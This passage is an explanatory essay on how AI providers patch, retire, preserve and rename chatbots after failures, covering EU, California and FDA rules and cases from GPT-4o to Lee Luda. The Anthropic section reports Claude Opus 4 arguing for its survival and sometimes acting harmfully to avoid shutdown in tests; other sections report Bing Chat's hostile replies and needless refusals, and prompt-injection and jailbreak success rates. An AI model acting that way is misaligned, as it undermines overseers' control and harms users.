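A provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. It must also report serious incidents, including death and serious harm to someone's health, even if the system caused the harm only indirectly. The usual deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or 10 days for a death. Until it has told the authorities, the provider may not alter the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The pharmacy could still close CareLine to customers at once, but it shouldn't retrain Model A and discard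 the old weights before reporting.

Most of the legal duties do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the rules apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period for systems already on the market. Under the Act, such a system generally stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. This spares companies from reassessing old products all at once, but it also gives them a reason to leave a faulty old model alone, because a thorough repair could bring the system under the full rules.

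### General-purpose models and the new ban

Models such as GPT-6 Astra come under a separate part of the Act, which covers general-purpose models and has applied since August 2025. Providers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents along with possible corrective measures. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after its main base training as part of the same model's life. Retraining therefore doesn't legally create a new model, even though every weight may change. A successor built on the same base could also count as the same model, so its provider could not easily argue that the old model's risks belonged to a different product.

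Since 2 December 2026, the EU has also banned certain systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies the ban to systems intended for this purpose. It also covers systems in which such output is foreseeable and reproducible if they lack reasonable safeguards to prevent it and correct reported misuse.

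Under this rule, a good patch could be enough after a failure, without a new model, since the possible safeguards it lists include refusal training, filters and limits on use. But the provider must also respond when people find ways around the patch, which would have mattered in the months when reporters were still getting sexualised images from Grok. The part of the ban that covers images made without consent is narrower than what the campaigners counted in Grok's output, since it leaves out pictures that don't reveal intimate parts, such as many in swimwear.

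### California's reports and the FDA's plans

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later training as well as the first run. These developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. A system card counts as the report if it contains the required information.

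A successor above the threshold therefore always needs a new report, while a patch needs one only if it counts as a substantial modification. The law doesn't define that phrase, but it requires each large developer to explain in a published safety framework how it decides. A company can still choose criteria that suit it, but it has to do so before customers ask about a particular update. SB 53 would also have changed the argument over GPT-4.1, because it defines a frontier model by computing power rather than by what competitors have released.

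The law gives some company-level promises legal force. Large developers must follow their published frameworks and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it. They also may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. OpenAI's promise about monitoring would be hard to prove false because it doesn't specify where the limit is.

SB 53 would do little for CareLine's customers even if Model A were large enough for the law to cover it. The law requires incident reports, generally within 15 days, for events such as a catastrophe or a loss of control that injures someone. One wrong answer about ibuprofen would not normally have to be reported.

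The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of a medical device that uses AI submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, the methods it will use to develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again, provided each one passes the agreed tests. A change outside the plan needs a new application if it could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change to the device's intended use.

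If CareLine were a medical device, its plan could allow retraining on new drug interactions, provided the new version missed no more than 1% of a fixed list of dangerous combinations. The pharmacy would have to set that limit before it knew how well the new version performed, so that it wouldn't be tempted to lower the standard afterwards. The plan probably couldn't cover Model B, because the pharmacy would have had to describe a model that nobody had built yet in enough detail to test it.

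The FDA also guards against a series of small approved changes slowly lowering the standard for later products. When a maker claims that its new device is equivalent to one that has changed under a plan, it must compare the new device with the version of the older device that the FDA originally reviewed.

| Rules | Does a patch trigger a fresh assessment? | Does a successor? | Who assesses it? |
|---|---|---|---|
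| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | If the change is unplanned and affects compliance or purpose | Almost always, unless planned in the first assessment | Often the provider itself |
| EU, general-purpose models | No separate trigger, but the duty to manage risks continues | Yes with a new base model, possibly not with the same one | The provider, supervised by the Commission |
| California, SB 53 | If the developer's own criteria make it a substantial modification | Yes, above the computing threshold | The developer, which publishes a report |
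| FDA, medical devices | Not within an authorised plan; outside one, if safety or effectiveness could change significantly | Usually | The FDA |

Only the FDA routinely requires companies to get permission before they sell a product with a significant change. In the other cases, a "fresh assessment" may be a document the company writes about its own model. Such a document is useful mainly if someone checks it.

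### How GPT-4o left ChatGPT

OpenAI retired GPT-4o twice, first when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card lists gpt-5-main as GPT-4o's successor, and ChatGPT users lost access to the old model immediately. Many protested. Some had grown attached to its agreeable manner, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), and OpenAI soon restored the model for paying subscribers.

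When it announced the second retirement, OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers had needed more time to move their creative work to a new model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It said it had used this feedback from the protest in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had more personality and let people adjust how warm or enthusiastic ChatGPT sounded.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in August 2025 to give plenty of notice if the company ever retired GPT-4o. OpenAI announced the retirement date on 29 January 2026 and ended access in ChatGPT on 13 February. Users had 15 days' notice, compared with the 60-day minimum that Anthropic sets for its own models.

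Some users kept access to GPT-4o longer than others. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that business and education customers could use it until 3 April in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for a particular task. Developers kept access through the API. Old conversations stayed in people's accounts, but newer models answered any new messages in them. The voice and image features, which ran on different models with a similar base to GPT-4o, also remained.

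OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o because the improvements users had asked for were now in place and only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure probably understates demand for the model. OpenAI had brought it back only for paying subscribers, so if the 0.1% is a share of all users, most of them could not have chosen it. ChatGPT also had hundreds of millions of users, and 0.1% of 500 million is half a million people.

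The first reason also soon became weaker. On 11 March, less than four weeks after retiring GPT-4o, OpenAI retired GPT-5.1, one of the two models it had named as having the improvements, so people who had switched to GPT-5.1 for its manner had to switch again.

OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms*, an AI-generated summary of press coverage, treats the retirement as a response to eight lawsuits alleging that the model's affirming answers contributed to suicides and mental health crises. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention the lawsuits.

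The order of events weakens this explanation, because OpenAI first removed GPT-4o on 7 August, before the parents of a 16-year-old filed the first of these wrongful-death suits later that month. The February retirement was also a general one that included GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and the original GPT-5 models. OpenAI would also have had little reason to leave GPT-4o in the API if it had decided the model was too dangerous to run.

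The lawsuits may still have affected the timing, or OpenAI's willingness to face a second protest. A company in court has good reason not to say it withdrew a product because it was dangerous, so OpenAI's silence is weak evidence about whether the lawsuits played a part. The safest conclusion is that OpenAI wanted to stop running an old model with few users, and that the lawsuits made keeping it less attractive.

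### Evidence, research and dependent users

Retiring a model can make it harder to find out in court what went wrong. The families usually have transcripts of what the chatbot said, but these don't show how often the model would have given the same answer, or whether a different system prompt would have prevented it. An expert has to re-run the conversation to find that out, and once the model is retired, the company may be the only one able to provide it.

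OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times under the same name, so the expert needs the weights of the right version. The expert also needs the system prompt, filters and memory feature that applied on that day. The GPT-4o models in the API don't come with ChatGPT's own instructions or a user's saved memories, so they may behave differently from the product the person used. Companies that expect a lawsuit generally have a legal duty to preserve relevant evidence, which for a chatbot should mean a working copy of the whole system.

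Federal courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a later fix as proof that the original product was defective, because companies might otherwise delay repairs. But California's courts, where families have filed many of the GPT-4o cases, allow such evidence in strict product liability claims. A developer may therefore worry that retiring a model will look like an admission of fault, though that is a poor reason to keep a dangerous model running.

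If researchers lose access to the old model, they can't compare it with its successor or use it to answer questions that arise only after its retirement, such as whether a fault discovered in Model B was already present in Model A.

The effect on users depends on how they had used the model. A business may have to rewrite and retest its prompts, as SplxAI did for GPT-4.1. A lonely person who talked to GPT-4o every night could open the same conversation on 14 February and find a different model replying in a different manner. The lawsuits make this loss difficult to weigh, because the people most attached to GPT-4o may also have been the ones it was most likely to harm. Giving them the model back would prolong the risk, but removing it at short notice could be a shock. Longer notice and a way to reach a person would help with the shock without requiring OpenAI to keep the model.

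### Anthropic's promise to keep the weights

In November 2025, Anthropic made a broader promise in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*. It will keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of future models that see significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. A successor is therefore covered as soon as it is released, and a model that fails in public stays covered.

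Anthropic gave four reasons why retiring a model can be harmful. Two are the losses to users and to research. The third is a safety risk. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement, especially by a model that did not share its values. It preferred ethical means, but when the scenario offered none, it sometimes took harmful actions to avoid being shut down. Anthropic hopes that gentler treatment will make such behaviour less likely. The fourth reason, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. A company that knows it can restore a model loses less by retiring it.

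For each retired model, Anthropic also promised a report and an interview with the model about its development and use. In a pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement but asked for more support for users attached to particular models. Anthropic then published a support page for them. The company does not promise to act on models' requests. A model's statements in an interview are weak evidence about why it failed. An investigator could learn more from the company's own analysis of the model's deployment, which it will keep with the interview transcripts.

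Storing a model's weights costs little, but running the model costs more. Anthropic says the cost of serving models to the public rises roughly in proportion to their number, so it promises to preserve old models but not to keep them available. It did keep Claude Opus 3 available after retiring it, to paying users of its app and to developers on request, but made no similar commitment for other models.

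The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised these steps as going beyond anything at other AI companies and said the main remaining work was to find practical ways to keep some access to old models. The commitment leaves other gaps for court cases. It covers the weights but not the prompts and filters around them, gives outsiders no right to test a preserved model, and lasts only as long as the company does. OpenAI's retirement announcement made no comparable promise about GPT-4o's weights.

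A promise to preserve an old model can also conflict with a regulator's order. The US Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models trained on improperly obtained data, as it did with the photo app Everalbum in 2021. If the problem is what a model has learned about private individuals, keeping a copy could continue part of the harm. Keeping a sealed copy for investigators would be a reasonable compromise in some cases, but the company can't decide that alone.

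### Old versions that stay in use

A successor protects only the people who use it. GPT-4o stayed in the API after it left ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a setting that lets some customers keep certain older models for a limited period while they adapt. These arrangements prevent sudden breakdowns in software that depends on the old model, but they also leave its faults in use, because training a successor does not change the old model's weights.

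Suppose the pharmacy has licensed Model A to a chain of clinics and gives them 60 days' notice before retiring it. Ten patients a day ask the clinics' chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen with warfarin. If Model A still approves the combination 60% of the time, it will give about 360 dangerous answers during the notice period, while CareLine's own customers are safely using Model B. The pharmacy can protect the clinics' patients without cutting off the service by keeping Model A running and adding its drug interaction filter to the clinics' version on the first day of the notice period.

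Keeping an old model available also helps attackers. Gray Swan tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra with prompt injections. Within 15 attempts per scenario, an estimated 27.0% of attacks succeeded against Sol and 8.5% against Astra, according to OpenAI's system card. The older models also did worse against known jailbreaks. Attackers had designed those jailbreaks to beat the older models, but a real attacker who can choose between versions can use them too, so a company that runs both is about as well protected as its weaker model.

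Developers could reduce the problem by treating a distrusted model's notice period differently from an ordinary one. They could tell customers exactly which fault the old version has, add safeguards that don't break existing software, and stop new customers from signing up. A 60-day wait is sensible when a model is retired only because a better one exists, but it is too long for an unfiltered model that tells people to take dangerous combinations of medicines.

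### Effects that outlast the model

Switching off every copy of a model doesn't undo what it has already done. Ehsan, Singh and colleagues (2022) call what remains the "algorithmic imprint", and *The Algorithmic Imprint* is also the title of their study of the algorithm that graded A-level exams in 2020. Schools in more than 160 countries use these exams. The pandemic had stopped students from sitting them, so exam boards asked teachers for predicted grades and used an algorithm to adjust them, partly based on each school's past results. The boards dropped the algorithm after protests.

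The researchers followed the consequences in Bangladesh for more than a year and carried out 47 interviews. They found that removing the algorithm had not removed its effects on schools, relationships, or individual students. The replacement still depended on the old system, because the boards fell back on predictions that teachers had made as data for the algorithm. Students had also had to plan their next steps while their results were in doubt, which a corrected grade could not undo.

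An exam algorithm that affects a whole year group at once is different from a chatbot that gives one person bad advice. The effects in Bangladesh may also have been unusually severe, because people far from the decision had little influence over it. But the same kind of remnant is easy to find at the pharmacy. A customer who asked about ibuprofen in May may still believe the answer in December and may have passed it on to a relative. A clinic may have copied the answer into a patient's notes.

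Changing CareLine will not correct the advice customers have already received. The pharmacy has to search the saved conversations for questions about blood thinners, check which answers were wrong, and have a pharmacist telephone the people who received the wrong answers. It should do this before it deletes the logs, and it needs to do so whether it patches, replaces or switches off Model A.

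## Renaming, relaunching and public trust

The pharmacy must also decide whether to bring its chatbot back as CareLine, a name some customers now associate with a woman in hospital, or rename it WellDesk. The choice may affect whether customers think to check its next answer about ibuprofen.

Four well-known chatbots stayed on the market, or had a follow-up, after a public failure.

| Chatbot | Name | Model | Company's stated reason |
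|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, then Zo (Microsoft) | Changed in 2016 | Similar technology, which Microsoft called more evolved | None known |
| Bing Chat, then Copilot (Microsoft) | Changed in November 2023 | No change announced with the name | To simplify the user experience |
| Bard, then Gemini (Google) | Changed in February 2024 | Changed up to two months before the name for free users | To match the name of its models |
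| Lee Luda (Scatter Lab) | Kept | Replaced in 2022 | To make "a better Lee Lu-da" |

When a company renames an AI product soon after a public failure, the timing is poor evidence that the failure was the reason. Technology companies rename products often, and a popular chatbot will usually have had an embarrassing failure in the previous year. It is more useful to ask what else changed with the name and whether users could find out.

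### New names for similar technology

Microsoft's chatbot Tay imitated a playful teenager. In March 2016 people on the message boards 4chan and 8chan organised a campaign to make it repeat racist views, and within a day it was posting Holocaust denial. Microsoft shut it down and apologised. That December the company introduced another chatbot, Zo, on the messaging app Kik, at first by invitation only.

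Zo differed most visibly in avoiding certain subjects. When someone asked about Donald Trump, who had just won the US election, it replied, "People can say some awful things when talking politics so I don't discuss," according to Fortune (2016).

The restriction did not always work. In July 2017 a BuzzFeed News reporter asked Zo about healthcare, and Zo said in its fourth message that the Quran was "very violent". It also gave an opinion on the capture of Osama bin Laden in response to a message containing only his name. Microsoft said that such answers were rare, that it had taken action to eliminate them, and that it would keep Zo running.

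Zo's remarks were much milder than Tay's, so the filters may well have helped. But Microsoft had seen no organised campaign against Zo, so the chatbot went wrong without a concerted effort to provoke it. BuzzFeed News reported that Zo used the same underlying technology as Tay, but Microsoft disclosed so little about either chatbot that outsiders couldn't tell how much of Zo was new. A user who knew about Tay had good reason to be wary of what Zo said about religion, while a teenager who found Zo on Kik might never have heard of Tay.

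Bing Chat kept its name for nine months after its best-known failure. Microsoft launched it in February 2023, and Microsoft (2023) describes it as combining web search with technologies including OpenAI's GPT-4. In long conversations its replies sometimes became hostile or emotional, and they included declarations of love to a New York Times columnist. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* explained that very long sessions could "confuse the underlying chat model". The company limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, counting one question and its reply as a turn. The system cleared the conversation after each session.

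The five-turn limit was a sensible patch for a fault that developed only in long conversations. It also had little effect on most users, since Microsoft's data showed that the vast majority found their answers within five turns. According to its early change notes, Microsoft soon raised the limit to six and added a turn counter and a choice of tones. But the chatbot became very guarded. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* found that it declined to answer even "How are you?"

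On 15 November 2023 Microsoft (2023) renamed Bing Chat Copilot "to simplify the user experience and make Copilot more accessible to everyone". The announcement mentioned no new model or safety change. Microsoft's earlier use of the name supports its explanation. It already sold Copilot tools for programmers and office workers, and about a week after the new Bing launched, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* called it "Your Copilot for the Web". That doesn't rule out other motives, but Microsoft was using the word before the new Bing had much of a bad record.

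Renaming Bing Chat as Copilot made failures harder to trace. Microsoft promoted a single Copilot, but Directions on Microsoft (2023) pointed out that the brand covered several assistants and that how they worked was more complicated. A report that "Copilot" had given a dangerous answer could therefore concern any of them. In February 2024 Bloomberg reported that Copilot had told a user who described having post-traumatic stress disorder that it didn't care whether they lived or died. Microsoft blamed prompts that people had written to get around its safety systems. The reply resembles Bing Chat's hostility a year earlier, but someone who knew only the new name would not have thought to ask whether the same fault had survived. The resemblance doesn't prove that it had, because Microsoft could have changed the model in the meantime.

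### A new model before the new name

Google's chatbot Bard first failed in one of the company's own advertisements in February 2023, when it claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Information Age explained that the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope had done so in 2004. Olson (2023) reported in *Google's AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad* that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $100 billion in market value in a day. Google said that the error showed the importance of rigorous testing and that it would give Bard to a group of trusted testers.

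At that time Bard ran on a model called LaMDA. Google's *Release updates* (2025), a public log of changes to the product, lists the changes that followed. In September 2023 Google improved a button that checks Bard's statements against Google Search. The button could help users catch a false claim about a telescope, but it did not make the model any less likely to produce one. On 6 December Google moved Bard to a new model, Gemini Pro, for text prompts in English. It extended the change to other languages on 1 February 2024 and renamed Bard as Gemini a week later.

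Google said it renamed Bard to Gemini because the product had always been meant to give people direct access to its models, and Gemini was its most capable model family. In *Bard becomes Gemini* (2024), Sissie Hsiao, the executive in charge, did not present the change as a response to any failure. Business Insider's *Google's AI product lead explains why the company is doing a 'clean-up'* (2024) reports that Google had previously planned to merge its chatbot and voice assistant as "Assistant with Bard", and dropped that name as well.

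Subscribers to the new Gemini Advanced plan got a new product name and a new model, Ultra 1.0, on the same day. Free users got the new name but kept Gemini Pro, so the renaming did not coincide with a model change for them. Their model had changed about nine weeks earlier in English and one week earlier in most other languages. Google then moved free users to Gemini 1.5 Flash in July 2024 and to 2.0 Flash in January 2025 without renaming the product.

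After Google renamed Bard Gemini, its AI products still gave confident false answers, as Bard had. In May 2024 the BBC reported that Google's AI search summaries, which ran on a model from the new Gemini family, had recommended glue to keep cheese on pizza. The summaries were a different product from the chatbot, so this doesn't show whether the chatbot had become more or less accurate since it was called Bard.

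Google introduced image generation in Bard on 1 February 2024 under the title "Create images with Bard". By the time it paused the generation of images of people three weeks later, it had renamed the product Gemini. Anyone searching for Bard's failures would therefore probably miss this failure.

### A new model under the old name

The South Korean start-up Scatter Lab did the opposite. Its chatbot Lee Luda had the persona of a 20-year-old student and was available on Facebook Messenger for 20 days from December 2020. The chatbot said it "despised" gay people and would "rather die" than live with a disability, according to South China Morning Post's *South Korean firm suspends LGBT-hating chatbot over hate speech*. People also discovered that Scatter Lab had trained it on private messages from users of another of its apps, many of whom said they had never agreed to this.

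The company suspended Luda on 12 January 2021. Three days later, it announced it would discard the chatbot's database and conversation model, as Asia Economy reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*.

In an interview with 채 (2021), in *Lee Lu-da 2.0*, Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-youn, defended the decision to continue. Kim said that some users had lost the only friend who accepted them, and that one had written that Luda wished them a happy birthday when their parents hadn't. Kim also claimed that 19 of about 20 controversial screenshots were manipulated or partly obscured, but conceded that the company's safeguards had been insufficient. The company had compiled its list of banned words from a trial with 2,000 people, and 820,000 people then talked to Luda.

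Luda 2.0 launched on 27 October 2022 with a different design. According to *Lee Lu-da outed as AI Frankenstein's monster*, the first Luda searched a database of separate sentences from people's conversations for the best response to each message. The second used a generative model to write new sentences. This made it much less likely to repeat a stranger's private message word for word, though generative models can sometimes reproduce their training data too. Scatter Lab also added a system that detected and penalised abusive users.

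Seungjin Lee's *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training* reports that 99.56% of the new chatbot's responses in a random sample were safe, against a target of 99%. At an unsafe rate of 0.44%, someone who received 300 replies in a day would still see an average of 1.3 unsafe ones. Users also talked to the new version about 40% more each week than to the previous model, so each would see more unsafe replies unless the unsafe rate had fallen by at least 29%. Scatter Lab gave no comparable rate for the first Luda. If it had discarded the old model as promised, nobody could run the same test on it.

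The old name did not deter all investors and users. SK Telecom later invested 15 billion won (about $11.2 million) in the company, according to *SK Telecom invests in chatbot start-up Scatter Lab*. But neither the investment nor heavy use by returning fans is good evidence about the people Luda had insulted, who may have stayed away.

Discarding the first Luda model did not settle the complaints about its training data. South Korea's privacy regulator ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won in April 2021. In June 2025, more than four years after the first Luda went offline, a Seoul court ordered the company to pay plaintiffs up to 400,000 won each. Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists that judgment as under appeal.

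### How people react to an AI error

Experiments suggest that when a company replaces a distrusted model, many customers will judge the new one partly by the old one's failure. In *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung report 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants in total. People learned about a mistake made by a government algorithm or by a human official, then judged a different algorithm or official. They generalised more from the algorithm's mistake than from the person's, because they thought algorithms were more alike than people are.

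CareLine's bad reputation could therefore affect WellDesk even among customers who don't know that the two are connected. Customers could also lose trust in other pharmacies' chatbots, which would be reasonable if a chatbot was built on the same base model but unfair if it had nothing in common with CareLine. The studies concerned public services, so the effect may be weaker for a product that customers choose themselves.

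People can also lose more trust in a model than its record justifies. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported five studies in which people saw forecasts from an algorithm, a person, both or neither, then chose whose future forecasts would determine their bonus. Those who had seen the algorithm's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it do better than the person. A company that publishes its chatbot's errors could therefore lose customers to a rival that has a worse chatbot but doesn't publish its errors.

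Apologies can help, but their effect depends on when people hear them. In *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015), Paul Robinette, Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner tested 319 people in a simulated office evacuation. A robot guide made a mistake and then apologised, promised to do better or gave people another reason to trust it. Each approach could restore trust if the robot used it when it next asked people to follow it, but not immediately after the mistake. By that logic, the pharmacy's apology would do more good beside the next answer about medicines than in a press release on the day of the scandal.

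In that experiment, words restored people's trust even though nobody had repaired the robot, so a rise in trust after an apology is not evidence that the fault is gone.

Trust is harder to repair after repeated failures. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert compared apologies, denials, explanations and promises from a robot co-worker that kept making mistakes. None fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy, and denials were the least effective. Switching off a system may not restore trust in its owner either. Xiao and colleagues cite the research on the abandoned exam algorithm as evidence that withdrawn systems can still erode trust in institutions.

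None of these experiments renamed a faulty chatbot or replaced its model, so they can't show whether customers would trust WellDesk more than CareLine. Researchers could test this fairly simply by showing everyone the same answers from the same model, calling it CareLine for half the participants and WellDesk for the rest, and counting how many check a doubtful answer with a pharmacist. If 40% checked under the old name and 30% under the new one, about 350 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In a second version, researchers could tell half of each group that the model had changed.

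### A broken link or a useful warning

Critics of renaming argue that it separates a product from its incident record. A customer who searches for WellDesk will not find the warfarin story, and neither will a clinic considering buying the product. The clinic's case is more serious because its staff would have known to ask about drug interactions if they had seen the story.

Outsiders can sometimes reconnect a renamed model to its predecessor. The AI Incident Database lists Wired UK's *Microsoft chatbot Zo is a censored version of Tay* (2016) under the Tay incident, so anyone who looks up Tay there can find Zo. But journalists had to notice the connection first, which was easy when the company was Microsoft. They would pay much less attention to a local pharmacy's chatbot.

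The argument for a new name is that it warns users not to rely on what they learned about the old system, including which answers to double-check. If the pharmacy replaces the model and keeps the name, as Scatter Lab did, returning users may assume they are using the old one. OpenAI's reuse of the name Sol created a similar risk.

This argument works only if names change when models do. Copilot's name changed with no announced change of model. For most free users, Gemini's name changed after the model, and later models arrived without a new name. A user who relied on names to detect technical changes would have wrongly inferred one in Copilot and missed several in Gemini.

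The critics therefore have the better argument about renaming as companies practise it. But banning new names would be excessive, because a product can outgrow its name for reasons unrelated to a failure. The pharmacy could choose any name for its chatbot if it also gave each model a version number and kept one public history under both names. Since few customers read version histories, it should also put a short notice in the chat window saying that WellDesk used to be CareLine and runs on a new model, and where to read about the warfarin case.

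### A history that covers both names

Google's single log for Bard and Gemini is a good start. It describes, dates and explains each change, so users can see that Gemini Pro arrived before the new name. But it is a poor record of failures. It has no entry for the pause in generating pictures of people, and it lists the feature's return on 9 October 2024 as an "added capability" for paying subscribers. Someone who relied on the log would think the feature was new and would not learn that Google had earlier withdrawn it because it went wrong.

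In its early notes on Bing Chat, Microsoft linked a specific change, the limit on chat turns, to a known fault and explained why it made the change. But these notes were blog posts about Bing, so someone who first used the product under the name Copilot would have had little reason to look for them.

A useful history would combine the two. The pharmacy's might look like this:

| Date | Name and model | Known incident | Change | Test result |
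|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | CareLine, Model A, March version | None known | Routine update | No test for drug interactions |
| May | CareLine, Model A, March version | Approved ibuprofen for a customer on warfarin, who went to hospital | New line in the system prompt | Wrong answers fell from 60 to 4 in 100 |
| June | CareLine, Model A, June version | The same | Retraining and a drug interaction filter | Without the filter, no wrong answers in 100 re-runs, but 12 in 100 during a refill order |
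| September | WellDesk, Model B | The same | New model and new name, with the filter kept | Both models' results on the same questions, including those only Model B got wrong |

The September row repeats the incident because there must be evidence that a new model doesn't share the fault. Without the unflattering result in the June row, a clinic might decide it didn't need the filter.

Publishing a detailed description of a failure can help attackers and expose the person who was harmed. The pharmacy can reduce both risks by describing the type of question and leaving out the customer's name and the exact wording of any trick that got past its filters. It can give the full cases to a regulator or an outside tester in confidence.

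The commercial cost is harder to avoid, since people may choose a company that stays silent over one that admits its errors. A disclosure rule for every provider of medical chatbots would remove most of that disadvantage. Until such a rule exists, the pharmacy can at least give the incident databases the chatbot's new name, so that a search for WellDesk also finds the warfarin case.
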